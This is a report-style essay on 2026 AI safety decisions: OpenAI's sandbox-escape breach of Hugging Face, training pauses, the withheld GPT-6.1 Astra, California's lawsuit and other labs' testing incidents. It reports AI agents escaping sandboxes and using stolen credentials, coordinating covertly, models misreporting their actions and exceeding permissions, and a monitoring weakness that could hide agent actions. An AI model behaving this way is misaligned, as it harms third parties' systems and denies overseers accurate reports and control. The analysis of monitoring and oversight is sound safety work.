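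### The Hugging Face breach

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its software had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AI agents, which are models that can take actions on a computer, had escaped from a sandbox, a testing environment meant to be isolated. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, as International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports.

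OpenAI had to decide whether to run a dangerous test, not whether to release a model. It could have run the test as planned, run it with stronger isolation and live monitoring, or waited until it had those protections. It went ahead with the test. Public accounts don't make clear whether anyone inside the company advised against it.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI discovered only after the breach that the agents had been using what amounted to a shared message board for months. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself about a week before OpenAI's announcement, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

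OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today. The replay makes the new system look better than it is, because OpenAI built it knowing what had happened. Still, with that much time, even a fairly slow monitor could have prevented the breach if someone had acted on the alert.

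Running the right test before the breach might have helped even more. OpenAI later built one that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond what it may touch. In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, exceeded its authorised target 48% of the time. If runs are independent, five would have had about a 96% chance of exposing the problem at that rate (1 − 0.52⁵). OpenAI could have found the problem with far fewer than tens of thousands of runs if it had thought to look for it.

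### The training pauses

After the breach, OpenAI stopped research in which its most advanced models could run code or use internet tools, and let it restart case by case. It then paused reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment for two weeks, and delayed its largest planned run for longer. It was responding to both the breach and early evidence about Astra's cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risk.

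OpenAI said the stricter security had caused significant costs and delays, but gave no total. The new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cuts the share that got through by about four-fifths. However, Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparedness work on AI self-improvement, said publicly that the model brought "an important decrease in monitorability", meaning it was harder to check what the model was doing. The Stack notes that OpenAI released it anyway. Carroll's post described a danger, but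 not what he had advised inside the company.

When a different model, still in training, reached a public chatbot on 20 September, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing it three minutes later. But OpenAI did not stop the training run until about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Under a rule OpenAI had announced in August, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false. On these timings, OpenAI had become much faster at noticing a problem but was still slow to act on it.

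During the 11-day pause that followed, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found unknown software flaws and configuration errors that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could trivially use without its monitors noticing. It fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The delay was probably worthwhile, since several of the flaws could have led to another breach.

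On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two safety groups, said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

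### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Researchers raised concerns during internal testing, and on 28 September the company said it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had and hadn't taken. Jain said it was also worse at "scope authorization", meaning that it would proceed without asking the user's permission and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

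Jain's account gives the direction of the change but not its size. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the Wall Street Journal's report didn't name the two evaluations on which the model had done worse. Outsiders therefore can't tell by how much the model missed the company's standard.

The new model had improved in that it was less likely to give up when a task became hard. Jain told CBS News that "there's a trade off" between staying within scope and avoiding that kind of laziness. For example, if an agent has to update a database but lacks permission, a lazy agent stops, a good one asks for it, and an overly persistent one looks for somebody else's password. Training that rewards finished tasks can encourage the third response.

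A combined score could easily have hidden this regression. For example, a hypothetical new model might finish 80% of tasks, up from the old model's 70%, but exceed its permissions in 3% of tasks, up from 1%. Most customers would call it better. Over a million tasks, though, it would exceed its permissions 30,000 times instead of 10,000, and just one of those cases could become a serious incident for a company.

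OpenAI could have released the model to fewer users or with tighter permissions. Instead it held the model back and kept GPT-6 Astra on sale. It said it would investigate the cause and hoped to use the same base model for later versions, so it lost one release but not the whole investment. Skipping an update was also easier because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the decision, and reports that Altman said on television that it was part of the normal course of business. If OpenAI does treat holding back a model as routine, that is encouraging, because it will do so more often.

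OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in the new test. But Mint reported that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. Both results can be right because the two tests set different tasks, but a perfect score on one test isn't enough to conclude that a model stays in scope.

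### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that it misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance by developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office said the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment.

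The complaint's figure of more than 80 incidents comes from OpenAI, which told Bonta's office how often it had lost control of agents during testing, and does not refer to confirmed cyberattacks. A company that records its failures carefully gives a prosecutor more to cite than one that doesn't look for them, which could discourage other developers from keeping good logs.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI developer had found. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions. His point about other developers is fair, but their incidents don't show that OpenAI took reasonable precautions.

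Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. A court could count violations differently, but the orders and forfeited profits would probably matter much more than the penalties. No court has ruled on the claims.

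Other states have brought cases too. Florida's attorney general alleged in June that OpenAI and Altman "ignored internal and external safety warnings", as SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports. This directly accuses them of overriding safety advice, but the state still has to prove who gave the warnings and who received them.

### Other developers in 2026

Google, Meta and Anthropic had similar testing incidents. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, which Google disclosed in September after the Wall Street Journal asked about the incidents. In one case the model guessed passwords, and in the others it found login details in a public repository. Anthropic found three break-ins when it reviewed 141,000 test runs. Meta blamed a configuration mistake during testing by Irregular, an outside security firm, and ITPro attributes incidents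 at OpenAI and Anthropic to misconfigurations by the same firm. Safety reviews at separate companies are less independent than they look if the companies rely on the same supplier's test environment.

These disclosures describe failures but not what safety staff had said beforehand. There is also no public record of what safety staff said before xAI released Grok 4 without a model card.

In November, Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays" but said that no safety or security incident had prompted the six-week postponement. Amodei may extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress by January, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic hasn't said whether its analysts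 recommended six weeks or why it chose that length.

Eadicicco reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. This is a useful precedent for a safety analysis unit because it gives analysts a fixed period before internal deployment, without having to argue for it each time.

### How the cases compare

| Decision | When the advice came | What the public accounts quantify | Who could hold the decision | Known delay |
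|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 trial in India | After the trial | Nothing | The joint safety board, if Microsoft had asked it | None |
| Bard | Before launch | Nothing | The reviewers' superiors | None |
| GPT-4o launch | In about a week before launch, with more analysis afterwards | Risk levels | OpenAI's leadership | None |
| GPT-4o update | Before launch | User trial, but not the testers' doubts | OpenAI's leadership | None before launch |
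| Claude Opus 4 | Before launch | Effect on weapons planning | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | None reported |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | Before launch | Risk level | OpenAI's leadership | Under four weeks |
| Training pauses | After incidents | Speed of alerts | OpenAI's leadership, and staff handling alerts | Two weeks for deployment-focused training, then 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Before the planned launch | Two areas got worse, with no scores | OpenAI's leadership | One cancelled release |

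Advice had more effect when it came before the company had set a date, or when the company had an easy alternative. Anthropic, for example, had its safeguards ready, and OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra. The testers of the GPT-4o update also spoke up in time, but they had only an impression to set against good scores. Strong figures weren't always necessary, though. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra even though the figures it has given for that model amount to very little.

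None of these accounts includes a probability of serious harm or an expected loss for each option. The analysts may have estimated both privately. From the outside, it looks as if companies mostly asked whether a model met their standard and seldom compared ways of releasing it.

In every case, executives, directors or a board that represented the companies had the power to hold back a release. The people who had done the tests could only try to persuade them. Staff who handle alerts at OpenAI are a partial exception because, under the August rule, they are expected to pause dangerous activity. That rule covers training and internal use, but not the decision to launch.

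Delay also hurt OpenAI more in 2026 than it would have in 2025, because the company was competing with several strong rivals and preparing to sell shares. According to InfoCom, OpenAI argues that common standards would let careful developers take precautions without falling behind. That is a good argument for the standards, but it doesn't explain why a company that could pause for 11 days after an escape couldn't take a few days before a launch to investigate testers' doubts.

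### The decisions nobody hears about

These cases are a poor guide to how often developers take safety advice, because ignored advice is more likely to become public. If an analyst asks for another week and the executive agrees, there is usually nothing to report, whereas reporters, former employees and lawyers take an interest in a warning that was ignored before an accident.

Suppose analysts object to 100 releases, and executives follow the advice 80 times and override it 20 times. If 5% of the followed objections and half of the overridden ones become public, outsiders will hear of four followed objections and ten overridden ones. They will conclude that executives override their analysts 71% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

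Companies can also distort the public record in the other direction, because they like to announce precautions that make them look responsible, as Anthropic did with Opus 4, but have little reason to disclose that they overrode an objection and no harm followed. Unnecessary delays are also hard to detect, since nobody can observe what would have happened if the company had launched. The record therefore can't show how often the analysts were right, either.

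Some current disputes are only partly public. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) cited more than two dozen sources on the debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, and some wanted to stop training new ones. The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than others to contact a reporter. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company might slow down or hold back even when that was costly, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

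The spokesperson's last point affects how to count these cases. If a company follows advice not to release a model but gives it to thousands of its own employees and agents, outsiders may count the decision as a success for caution even though much of the risk remains. The Hugging Face attack, for example, involved unreleased models. A developer could correct most of these distortions, without describing any single case, by publishing how many objections its analysts raised to releases and to internal uses, and how many were overridden.
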